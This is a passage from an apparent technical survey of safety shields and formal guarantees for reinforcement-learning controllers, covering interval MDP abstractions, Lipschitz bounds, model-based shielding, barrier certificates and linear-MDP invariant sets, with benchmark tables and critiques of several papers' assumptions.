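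DARSY divides the permitted error β among all the intervals, then looks for the policy with the highest probability of success against the adversary. It accepts rules that a run can fulfil in finitely many steps, such as reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle, or staying safe for 15 steps. Leaving the gridded region counts as failure. Value iteration works upwards from a success probability of 0, so stopping early is harmless here, unlike in a computation of risk.

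DARSY's guarantee gives the confidence level separately from the probability of success, whereas Reed and Lahijanian's formulas combine the two. For one benchmark, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, DARSY reports a success probability of at least 0.974 with 99.9% confidence.

### More samples and smaller cells

In the example of a system on a line, *forward* adds 0.1 plus noise between −0.05 and 0.05, and positions from 1.0 on are unsafe. L is 1 because two starting points stay the same distance apart under the same noise. From the cell [0.8, 0.9), the true risk of going forward ranges from 0 to almost 0.5.

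Suppose one sample starts at 0.88 and ends at 0.96. The farthest point of the cell is 0.08 from the start, so the box runs from 0.88 to 1.04 and touches the unsafe region. But with the same noise, even a start at the top of the cell would have ended at 0.98. The box is too large because the Lipschitz constant limits how far the successor can move but doesn't give the direction.

If the starting points are spread evenly over the cell, the share of boxes that touch the unsafe region approaches 68.75% as the number of samples grows. The upper end of the interval therefore approaches 0.69, although the true risk never exceeds 0.5. The table shows this limit and the effect of halving the cell. The finite-sample values are approximate and assume an error probability of one in a million per interval, with each count at its expected value.

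| Cell | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Unlimited samples | Highest true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.8, 0.9) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| [0.8, 0.85) | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.125 | 0 |
| [0.85, 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

More samples reduce only the statistical error, and smaller cells reduce the error from oversized boxes. A shield with a risk limit of 0.15 would block *forward* in the lower half with 1,000 samples and allow it with 100,000. In the undivided cell, no amount of data would change its decision. With cells 0.01 wide, the excess over the highest true risk in a cell shrinks to at most 0.025 in the limit of infinite samples.

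Where the samples start also matters. The farthest point from the centre of a cell is only half a cell away, so samples that start there give the smallest possible boxes. If all samples start at the centre, the limits are 0.5 for the whole cell and 0 for its lower half, both exactly right. Badings and colleagues sample from the centres in their benchmarks, but recordings of a real machine start wherever the machine was at the time.

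The lower ends of the intervals are harder to improve. If L is at least 1, every box is at least as wide as the cell in which its sample started, so no box fits inside a target cell of the same size. The lower end then stays at 0 however many samples the designers collect. In the example, the true probability of moving from [0.8, 0.9) to [0.9, 1.0) is at least 0.5, but the computed lower end is 0.

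Nazeri and colleagues ran into this problem in a test where a simulated car has to reach a goal in a small maze. Their first model, on a grid of 12 × 12 cells, gave no useful guarantee. They then divided each cell into nine parts, called voxels, whose boxes can fit inside a full-sized cell. The controller can also apply a different input in each voxel. The test used 200 million samples, or about 1,300 for each combination of voxel and input. Building the model took 72 minutes, and computing the policy took less than a second.

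They count too few intervals to justify their stated confidence of 95%. The finished model has 8,199 transitions, so they allow each interval an error probability of 0.05 / 10,000. But each of these intervals combines the results for nine voxels, and for each voxel the program chose the best of 121 inputs by comparing intervals computed from the same data. To cover every interval the program compared, they would have to divide the 0.05 among about 23 million intervals, which would take roughly 60% more samples at the same precision. DARSY avoids the problem by treating every input as a separate action and counting all the intervals.

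### Cells that no sample reached

Judging by the number 8,199, the car's model also appears to leave out transitions that never occurred in the data. Leaving them out isn't justified, because the Clopper-Pearson interval for such a transition has a positive upper end, but keeping them all can make the guarantee useless. With 1,000 samples and an error probability of one in a billion, the upper end for a cell that no box touched is about 0.021. If all the lower ends are zero, the adversary can put all the probability on about 50 such cells, choosing the most harmful ones.

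DARSY reduces this problem by sampling in two phases. It uses a small first batch to find roughly where the successors fall and takes the cells in that area as candidates. It then uses a second, independent batch to compute a probability interval for each candidate and one more for landing anywhere else, which counts as failure. Outside the candidate area, the adversary can now exploit only one small upper bound instead of tens of thousands. The second batch has to be independent because Clopper-Pearson intervals aren't valid if the target cells were chosen by looking at the same samples.

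Within the candidate area, the adversary can still add up the small upper bounds of many cells' probability intervals. *Beyond Interval MDPs* gives an example with known dynamics in which the real system lands in one of two particular cells with a probability of at least 0.2. The separate intervals for the two cells both start at zero, so the adversary can assign both cells a probability of zero.

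Two-layer intervals prevent some of this. The tool groups neighbouring cells into blocks, such as 3 × 3, and also computes an interval for each block. The adversary must satisfy both sets of intervals. A box that overlaps two cells may lie entirely inside their block, which raises the lower end of the block's interval. In the pendulum benchmark, the Lipschitz constants make every box at least 1.15 times as wide as a cell, so no box fits inside a cell, but many can fit inside a block. A block that the system rarely enters also gets one small upper end instead of the sum of its cells' upper ends.

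The second layer splits the permitted error among more intervals, which makes each one slightly wider. Computing the policy also takes several times as long.

### What the benchmarks show

Badings and colleagues tested DARSY on 13 tasks with one to four state variables, using a laptop and a confidence level of 99.9%. The table gives the guaranteed success probability for seven of these tasks. Sample counts are per cell and input, and the last column gives the time to build the one-layer model from 100,000 samples.

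| Task | Variables | Cells | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 100,000, two layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, reach goal | 1 | 1,001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.738 | 1 min |
| Double integrator (a mass on a line) | 2 | 2,704 | 0.917 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 42 s |
| Pendulum, bounded noise | 2 | 40,200 | 0.416 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 4 min |
| Pendulum, Gaussian noise | 2 | 40,200 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 0.743 | 4 min |
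| Mountain car | 2 | 250,500 | 0.055 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 17 min |
| Steered vehicle, reach goal | 3 | 127,500 | 0.356 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 55 min |
| Temperature, stay safe | 4 | 20,736 | 0.617 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 23 min |

Much of the gap between these bounds and 1 comes from failures that never happened. In a smaller temperature task with two variables and 144 cells, the model has about 21,300 intervals, so each has an error probability of about one in 21 million. If none of 1,000 samples leaves the candidate area, the upper end for leaving it is 0.0174. Over 15 steps, the horizon in the tool's own safety example, the adversary can then reduce the probability of staying safe to

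(1 − 0.0174)¹⁵ ≈ 0.768

which is exactly the bound that DARSY reports. All 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe. With 10,000 samples the bound rises to 0.973, and with 100,000 to 0.997, so ten times as many samples reduce the loss to about a tenth. Tasks with many steps suffer most, because the adversary can use this small probability at every step. This is why the mountain car starts at 0.055.

Gaussian noise causes a different problem by spreading the pendulum's successors over about 196 candidate cells for each cell and input, compared with 43 when the noise is bounded. This gives the adversary more upper ends of intervals to combine. Two-layer intervals help most in such cases. With 1,000 samples, the bound for this pendulum is zero with either kind of interval, but the policy from the plain model succeeded in 10.8% of simulated runs and the policy from the two-layer model in 99.7%. The algorithm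 has no basis for choosing between inputs if the worst case is equally bad for all of them.

The amounts of data are far beyond what a physical machine could supply. The mountain car has three inputs, so 100,000 samples for each cell and input add up to about 75 billion transitions, which would take about 2,400 years to record at one per second. DARSY can also use recorded data, but at this scale the samples have to come from a simulator, and the guarantee then applies to the simulator.

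### One variable at a time

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* divides the guarantees in this field into statistical guarantees, those based on Lipschitz continuity and those that exploit the system's structure. DARSY combines the first two. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) adds the structural assumption that each variable of the next state has its own noise, independent of the noise in the others. The probability of landing in a cell is then a product with one factor per variable, so the model stores an interval for every slice of each axis instead of one for every target cell.

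For a system with n variables, κ slices per axis and |A| actions, a full table has 2κ²ⁿ|A| entries, and a factored one has 2nκⁿ⁺¹|A|. With four variables and 30 slices per axis, the factored table is 6,750 times smaller. The saving is smaller in practice because neither program stores impossible transitions.

The intervals also become tighter, mainly because a box has to fit between the borders of a slice along one axis at a time, rather than inside a whole cell along all axes at once. Splitting the permitted error among fewer intervals also helps, but less. In the four-variable example, it reduces the samples needed for a given precision by about 27%.

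The comparison is with the 2025 method by Nazeri and colleagues, at a 95% confidence level. In each pair of numbers, the first is the result without factoring and the second is the result with it.

| System | Variables | Cells | Memory (MB) | Bound, 1,000 samples | Bound, 25,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 2,601 | 32, 11 | 90.1%, 91.8% | 99.6%, 99.7% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 162, 35 | 35.0%, 49.4% | 89.3%, 90.8% |
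| Mountain car | 2 | 250,000 | 369, 140 | 7.4%, 9.4% | 88.8%, 90.2% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 6,197, 401 | 0.1%, 26.8% | 86.1%, 92.2% |
| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | 80,202, 3,393 | none, 50.2% | none, 86.8% |

The largest gain given in the abstract is 25 percentage points, but the unicycle with 1,000 samples gains slightly more. Memory use falls most for the planar robot, by a factor of about 23. This robot moves on a flat surface with friction, and its state consists of two positions and two speeds. Its unfactored model was too large for the computer's 18 GB of memory. Building the factored model from 25,000 samples per cell and input took 2 hours and 17 minutes.

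Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues describe four-dimensional systems as previously intractable for methods of this type, but DARSY also handled four variables in its temperature task. The robot's grid was finer, with 30 divisions per variable to DARSY's 12, and so had 39 times as many cells. Nazeri and colleagues didn't compare factoring with two-layer intervals, which might have closed part of the gap.

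Independent noise is a strong assumption, because a random push during a time step changes both a vehicle's speed and its position. In the tests, the double integrator has separate noise for speed and position, and the unicycle has noise only in its heading. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues note that a change of coordinates sometimes makes the noise independent.

They also prove that wider intervals cannot make up for a violation of this independence assumption on the chosen grid. Suppose a drone hits a chimney only if the wind pushes it both north and east, and a gust has a 0.5 probability of doing both and otherwise does neither. The true risk is 0.5, but a factored model with the correct probability of 0.5 for each direction gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Wider intervals might raise this number, but no product of two probabilities can describe a wind that always pushes in both directions or in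 neither. The confidence level doesn't cover this error because it assumes independence.

### Unlimited time

DARSY can guarantee that a system eventually reaches a goal, but it can guarantee safety only for a fixed number of steps. As in a finite model with an unknown transition graph, the upper end of a transition's probability interval never reaches zero. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues prove that the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is therefore zero for every controller, no matter how much data is used, even if the real system is almost certain to stay safe.

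They also give a test that identifies exactly which rules have this problem. It finds the groups of states in the rule's automaton that a run can enter but never leave. If the rule fails in every such group that the run can reach, the guaranteed probability is zero. For "never hit an obstacle", the only such group is the state *broken*. "Reach the goal without hitting an obstacle" has a second group, which means that the goal has been reached, so a positive guarantee is possible. A positive guarantee is also possible for "keep returning to the charger forever", because the automaton can always recover from a long absence.

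Passing this test doesn't make such long-run rules easy to check, because the adversary can still delete any transition whose probability interval includes zero. The standard method for ordinary MDPs finds the states from which success is certain and maximises the probability of reaching them. Bahmani and colleagues give an example in which this method guarantees a success probability of 1/3, although the controller can achieve 2/3.

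They classify the models of Nazeri and colleagues as unstable for this reason, and their own algorithms and experiments cover only stable models. They expect models from reinforcement learning to be stable because every observed transition has a positive probability, but this holds only if the designers also rule out every transition they haven't observed. With boxes around the samples, even a transition that occurs in most samples can have a lower bound of zero on its probability.

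A known limit on the noise solves part of the problem. Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, assume additive noise that always lies between l and h, and bound the noise-free successor of any state x by

xᵢ⁺ − L · |xᵢ − x| − h ≤ f(x, u) ≤ xᵢ⁺ + L · |xᵢ − x| − l

Every sample gives such a bound, and the designers can use the tightest on each side. In the example on the line, suppose one sample of *forward* goes from 0.82 to 0.96 and another from 0.825 to 0.88. With noise between −0.05 and 0.05, the first sample implies that f(0.82) is at least 0.91, and the second that it is at most 0.935. The next position from 0.82 then lies between 0.86 and 0.985. These two samples therefore rule out a violation, which Clopper-Pearson could not do with any number of samples.

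Repeating this for all points in a cell gives a list of the cells the system might enter next, and the upper bound on the probability of entering any other cell is zero. The list needs no confidence level and can only get shorter as data arrive, which Sağlam and colleagues use to update their solution instead of recomputing it. Overestimating L or the noise limits makes the list longer but doesn't make it wrong. Gaussian noise has no such limits, so permanent safety still can't be guaranteed, as with the Gaussian process shield.

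### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The Lipschitz constant is now the main thing that someone has to know in advance. Badings and colleagues suggest getting it from expert knowledge, worst-case reasoning about a model with unknown parameters, or statistical estimation under further assumptions. Their pendulum benchmark uses a separate constant for each pair of variables. The constant for the angle's effect on the next speed is 1.5. This matches the pendulum's equation, in which a change of 1 radian in the angle changes the acceleration by at most 15 radians per second squared, over a time step of 0.1 seconds. The benchmark therefore shows how well the method works when someone who knows the equations supplies the constants.

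An engineer who doesn't have the system's equations might estimate L from the steepest change in the data. Without noise, this gives only a lower limit on L, because the steepest place may lie between the samples. Noise can make the estimate far too high. On the line, two samples that start 0.001 apart can end about 0.1 apart because of noise, which gives an estimate of about 100 when the true constant is 1.

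More careful estimates exist, but they need a lot of data. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) estimates a related constant, which limits how fast the distribution of the next state can change. For n samples and d variables, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), so halving it takes 32 times as many samples for two variables and 512 times as many for six. The result also holds only in the limit of unlimited data, so it doesn't certify an estimate from any particular dataset.

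The consequences of a wrong constant depend on the direction of the error. In the cell [0.8, 0.9), with all samples starting at the centre, the upper end for a violation has the following limits:

| Constant used | Upper end with unlimited samples |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (too small) | 0.25 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 |
| 2 (too large) | 1 |

A constant that is too large makes the model useless here, but not unsafe. One that is too small can make it unsafe. With a constant of 0.5, a shield with a risk limit of 0.3 would allow *forward* throughout the cell, although the risk near the top is almost 0.5. The output would not reveal the mistake, because more samples only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

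Some systems have no valid Lipschitz constant. If a bouncing ball hits the ground just before a time step ends, it is moving up when the step ends, while a ball that starts slightly higher is still moving down. No finite L bounds this jump in velocity. Brorholt and colleagues can handle the ball with simulations because they don't extrapolate from their samples, but for the same reason they have no proof.

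### From one policy to a shield

DARSY and the two methods by Nazeri and co-authors each return a single policy, not a shield. But the interval MDP doesn't depend on the policy, so if its intervals are valid, they are valid for all policies at once.

This makes a shield possible without new statistics. DARSY already computes the worst-case value of every action in every cell before it picks the best. Allowing every action whose value is high enough would give a shield that limits the risk of each action. Reed and Lahijanian's algorithm or the budget shield could instead bound the risk of the whole run. A network can choose different permitted actions at different points in the same cell, because the induction proof for Reed and Lahijanian's shield needs only intervals that are valid at every point.

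Such a shield could cover only a limited number of steps. In the pendulum model with bounded noise, about 5.2 million intervals share a total error probability of 0.001. With 100,000 samples for each cell and input, the upper bound on the probability of leaving the candidate area is at least 0.00023, even where no sample came close to leaving it. The adversary can choose this probability at every step, so the worst-case violation probability would reach a threshold of 0.05 after about 220 steps, or 22 seconds. With 1,000 samples, it would stay below the threshold for only two steps. For longer missions, the designers would need more samples or a limit on the noise.

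The intervals could also help to check a fixed network that chooses from a finite list of actions, by replacing the equations that the verifiers described earlier need. If the verifier can't rule out either of two actions in a cell, the adversary chooses between them. The resulting bound on the risk holds at the confidence level of the intervals.

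## Methods that do without a grid

With 20 cells per dimension, a grid over two state variables has 400 cells, one over six has 64 million, and one for a robot with 11 variables has about 2 × 10¹⁴. The six-variable spacecraft model was manageable only because it had about six divisions per variable. Factored abstractions shrink the transition table but still list every cell. A grid over camera images is infeasible, since even a 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers.

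### Simulating futures in a learned model

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the grid with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next. The world model is DreamerV3, which compresses each observation into a shorter description, the latent state, and predicts how that state will change. The algorithm also trains a task policy for earning reward, a backup policy for avoiding violations, and safety critics that estimate how many violations lie further ahead. The designers only have to label which states break the rule.

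At every step, the shield works as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model simulates m possible futures that start with this action and continue with the task policy.
3. The shield computes the share of futures without a violation.
4. If the share is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses one.

Here Δ is the acceptable probability of a violation within the lookahead, and ε allows for errors in the estimate. In tests on Atari games, Goodall and Belardinelli set Δ to 0.1, ε to 0.09 and m to 512, so at least 507 of the 512 futures had to be safe. Each simulation ran for 15 steps, and the critics' estimate covered the next 15.

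After the current action, the simulations follow the network's policy instead of assuming careful behaviour, so the shield intervenes earlier if that policy is reckless.

The table shows the number of violations during 10 million training steps, with one run per entry. The middle column gives results for a version of DreamerV3 that penalises violations during training.

| Game | DreamerV3 | With penalty | With shield |
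|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield helped in every game, but by very different amounts. In Enduro, an older algorithm with no shield had only 108,000 violations.

In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) then applied the method to simulated robots that steer by camera and have continuous states and actions. At first the two policies conflicted, because the task policy kept proposing a shortcut through a hazard and the backup policy kept braking. Adding a penalty for predicted violations to the task policy's training reduced the conflict. In three tasks with five runs each, the shield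 with the simplest penalty had 43% to 63% fewer violations than the penalised DreamerV3, and 10% to 33% less reward. In the easiest task, the shielded robot still broke the rule about 9,000 times in a million frames. Some of these violations were expected because all the components start untrained, but a shield with a guarantee during training would have prevented them.

### Simulated samples and real ones

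The method drops both assumptions, the finite state space and the known dynamics. In their place, the 2024 theorem assumes that the learned model is accurate in every state. It measures the error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a lookahead of n steps, the divergence between the true and the learned next-state distribution must be at most ε²/(2n²). The estimated probability of safety is then within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of simulated futures is at least

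m = (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

The proof splits ε in half. The divergence condition limits the model's error in the probability of any event to ε/(2n) per step, which adds up to at most ε/2 over n steps. Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error to the other ε/2.

With the Atari settings and a lookahead of 30 steps, the model may be wrong by at most 0.0015 per step, and 512 futures give a δ of about 0.25. About 1,300 futures would reduce δ to 0.01. (The 2023 paper allows a total variation distance of ε/n, or 0.003. Under the usual definition of that distance, the model error alone could then use up all of ε.)

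Simulating more futures takes only computing time, but making the model more accurate takes real data. The 2023 paper gives a formula for how much data is needed in a finite MDP. For a state with four actions and four possible successors, an error of 0.003 at 95% confidence requires about 11 million visits to each action, more than the whole Atari training run. No such formula exists for a latent model. Training DreamerV3 lowers an upper bound on the divergence, but nobody knows how close the divergence gets to the required value.

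Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who include Belardinelli, object that existing shields on learned dynamics generally lack finite-sample guarantees because they rely on Monte Carlo sampling or learned latent representations. Goodall and Belardinelli's method relies on both. A finite-sample guarantee would establish how safe the real system is after a given number of real transitions, but Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem is stated only in terms of simulated transitions.

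Goodall and Belardinelli had partly anticipated the objection. In the conference abstract of their 2024 paper, they concede that the theorem's assumptions are non-trivial, but point out that earlier results show how much data is enough to satisfy them in particular settings. Their examples include linear systems and some kernel-based models, but no neural world model trained on images. The full paper adds that the model may need to be accurate only in states that matter for safety. Heck and colleagues likewise say that learned models could support provably safe shields if their accuracy could be formally guaranteed.

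A later method replaces the world model with Gaussian processes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) assume the designers already have a simple backup controller and a safe region it never leaves. Before each action, the shield predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for each of the next N steps, assuming the network acts once and the backup controller then takes over. The shield allows the action if the ellipsoids avoid all unsafe states and the last one lies inside the safe region. The error tolerances of the individual steps add up to a limit for the whole run.

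By the end of training, this shield was preventing every violation in ten tasks, although some had occurred early on. In the largest task, a hopping robot with 11 variables, the shield overrode the network at every step. The stated probabilities are too optimistic, because the formula for the ellipsoids' width is correct only for a single variable. At a tolerance of one in 10,000, an ellipsoid of that width contains an 11-variable state with about 76% probability.

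*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves guarantees for finite MDPs with unknown probabilities. The version with a latent model guarantees safety only if the model is correctly calibrated.

### Barrier functions

Certificates avoid the grid in another way. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a certificate as a function on the state space whose existence proves that the system has a certain property. For safety, the usual certificate is a barrier function B. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and in every safe state x it satisfies

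E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + c

where x′ is the next state under the controller and c ≥ 0 is a constant. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps from x₀ is then at most

B(x₀) + cT

The proof is the same as for the inductive bound β in a finite MDP, except that the expected value of B may rise by up to c at each step. If c = 0, the bound holds for unlimited time, as β does.

For example, suppose a controller halves the distance to zero at every step, so that x′ = 0.5x + v, where v is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The system is unsafe at a distance of 1 or more from zero and starts at 0.1. The function B(x) = x² gives

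E[B(x′)] = 0.25x² + 0.01

so c = 0.01 works. The risk over ten steps is at most 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11, and after 99 steps the bound reaches 1 and is useless. The function exp(30(x² − 1)) is also a barrier function, with c ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. It bounds the risk over a million steps by about one in 18 million. Both proofs are correct and neither needs any cells, but the first gives no hint that the system is so safe.

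### A network proposes and a solver checks

A good barrier function for a complicated system is hard to guess. Abate describes a search that alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a neural network to satisfy the inequalities at a finite set of sample points, with a loss that penalises every violation. The verifier then searches the entire state space for a point where an inequality fails. It uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. If the solver finds such a point, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the network is a valid certificate, however it was trained.

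Learning a certificate and checking it with a solver doesn't require a finite state space, but it does require known dynamics, because the solver works with the system's equations. This avoids storing a transition table and a value for every cell, as well as the error from treating all points in a cell alike. But the solver still has to cover every state, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Abate lists scalable solvers among the field's acute needs. A failed search is also hard to interpret, since the system may be safe even if the learner never finds a certificate.

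The expected value in the inequality depends on the controller, so an ordinary barrier function certifies only that controller. If the designers retrain the network, they have to check the certificate again and may need a new one. Some tools, such as Fossil, search for a controller and its certificate together.

A control barrier function is more flexible because it requires only that every safe state has some action that satisfies the inequality. A shield can then allow every action that satisfies it, and the same proof gives the bound B(x₀) + cT for any network behind the shield. The solver's task is harder because it must show that such an action exists in every safe state. The shield also has to evaluate the expected value while the machine is running.

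*Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* also does not require known dynamics. According to Abate, its method derives a statistical guarantee for the certificate from the training samples instead of using a solver. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high confidence over the data, the certificate is unlikely to fail on a new sample from the same source. It doesn't cover every state, and it may no longer apply if the system is used under different conditions. A Lipschitz constant could extend the inequalities to the points between samples, but the samples would then have to cover the state space densely. With 20 samples per dimension, six variables again require 64 million.

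### Rules on continuous states and actions

Kim and colleagues define a shield directly on real-valued observations and actions. Their main example is a wheeled robot that navigates unknown obstacles using 23 laser distance readings. Its rules are logical formulas with arithmetic. One forbids turning right if any reading is below a threshold that depends on the robot's shape and largest turn. Another limits how far the robot may drive forward, given the readings ahead.

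Before deployment, a program checks that the rules are realizable, meaning that for every possible observation at least one action satisfies all of them. At run time, the shield allows the network's proposed action if it satisfies the rules. Otherwise a solver looks for an action that satisfies them, and an optimiser can choose one close to the network's proposal. Kim and colleagues note that this does not yet run in real time.

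The check can find problems that tests miss. To stop the robot from going in circles, one rule forbids repeating a recent action in the same place. Unlike the collision rules, this rule divides positions and actions into cells. With a memory of 100 steps and a fine division of the actions, the shield always found a permitted action in 500 test episodes, but the check showed that it could run out of permitted actions.

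| Agent | Collisions without shield | Collisions with collision rules | Success without shield | Success with all rules and optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3% | 0% | 87% | 92% |
| Expert B | 3% | 0% | 88% | 90% |
| Expert A without laser data | 78% | 0% | 22% | 69% |

Each figure is an average over 500 runs. With all the rules in place, the agent without laser data still collided in about 1% of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to the robot's limited view and say that more laser beams would prevent them.

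The method doesn't need a finite state space or a finite list of actions, but the designers must know the safety-relevant part of the dynamics, and it must be deterministic. For the robot, this means knowing its size, the position of its sensors and exactly how far each command moves it. They don't need a map. Looking one step ahead is enough because the robot can stop at once. A drone at full speed near a wall may have no safe action left, so its designers would have to find their own rule for slowing it down in time.

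The realizability check doesn't show that the rules are correct. In an introductory example from Kim and colleagues, an agent moves along a line and must not go below zero. Their rule forbids any step a below −1 when the position x is below 1. At x = 0.5, a step of −0.9 satisfies the rule but takes the agent to −0.4. The rule is realizable, but a shield could enforce it perfectly and still let the agent go below zero. The correct rule is x + a ≥ 0.

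### Invariant sets from data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, compute a shield for unknown dynamics by assuming a particular structure. In a linear MDP, the probability of landing in any set A is

P(A | x, u) = Σ φᵢ(x, u) · νᵢ(A)

where the designers know the features φᵢ but not the weights νᵢ(A). The expected value of any function of the next state is then a weighted sum of the features, and least squares can estimate its weights. Every recorded transition helps to predict the result of every action in every state, whereas the methods that count transitions need separate samples for each cell.

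The program subtracts a margin for statistical error from these estimates, then computes a set of states in which some action keeps the system inside the set with high probability. The shield allows only such actions. The set is certified on a second, independent dataset because the first was used to choose it. The designers must also supply an initial safe set where the learner can start collecting data.

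The method does not need known dynamics, but for continuous states it still evaluates the set on a lattice of points. In a test with a car in a valley, the lattice had 200 × 30 = 6,000 points for two variables, while the model had 108 features. The lattice would grow with the number of variables, as any grid does, but the amount of data needed would depend on the number of features.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield with two learning algorithms. For each algorithm, 9 of 30 training runs were free of violations without the shield, and all 30 were with it. The shield raised the number of runs that reached the goal from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and lowered it from 23 to 20 for the other.

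However, the simulated car does not satisfy the assumption. In a linear MDP with smooth features, two nearby states must have almost the same distribution over next states. The car moves without noise, so two different states always lead to different next states, and their distributions don't overlap. The theorem also subtracts a correction for the spacing of the lattice. By its formula, the correction here would be roughly 10, and a probability is at most 1, so the theorem could not have certified any state.
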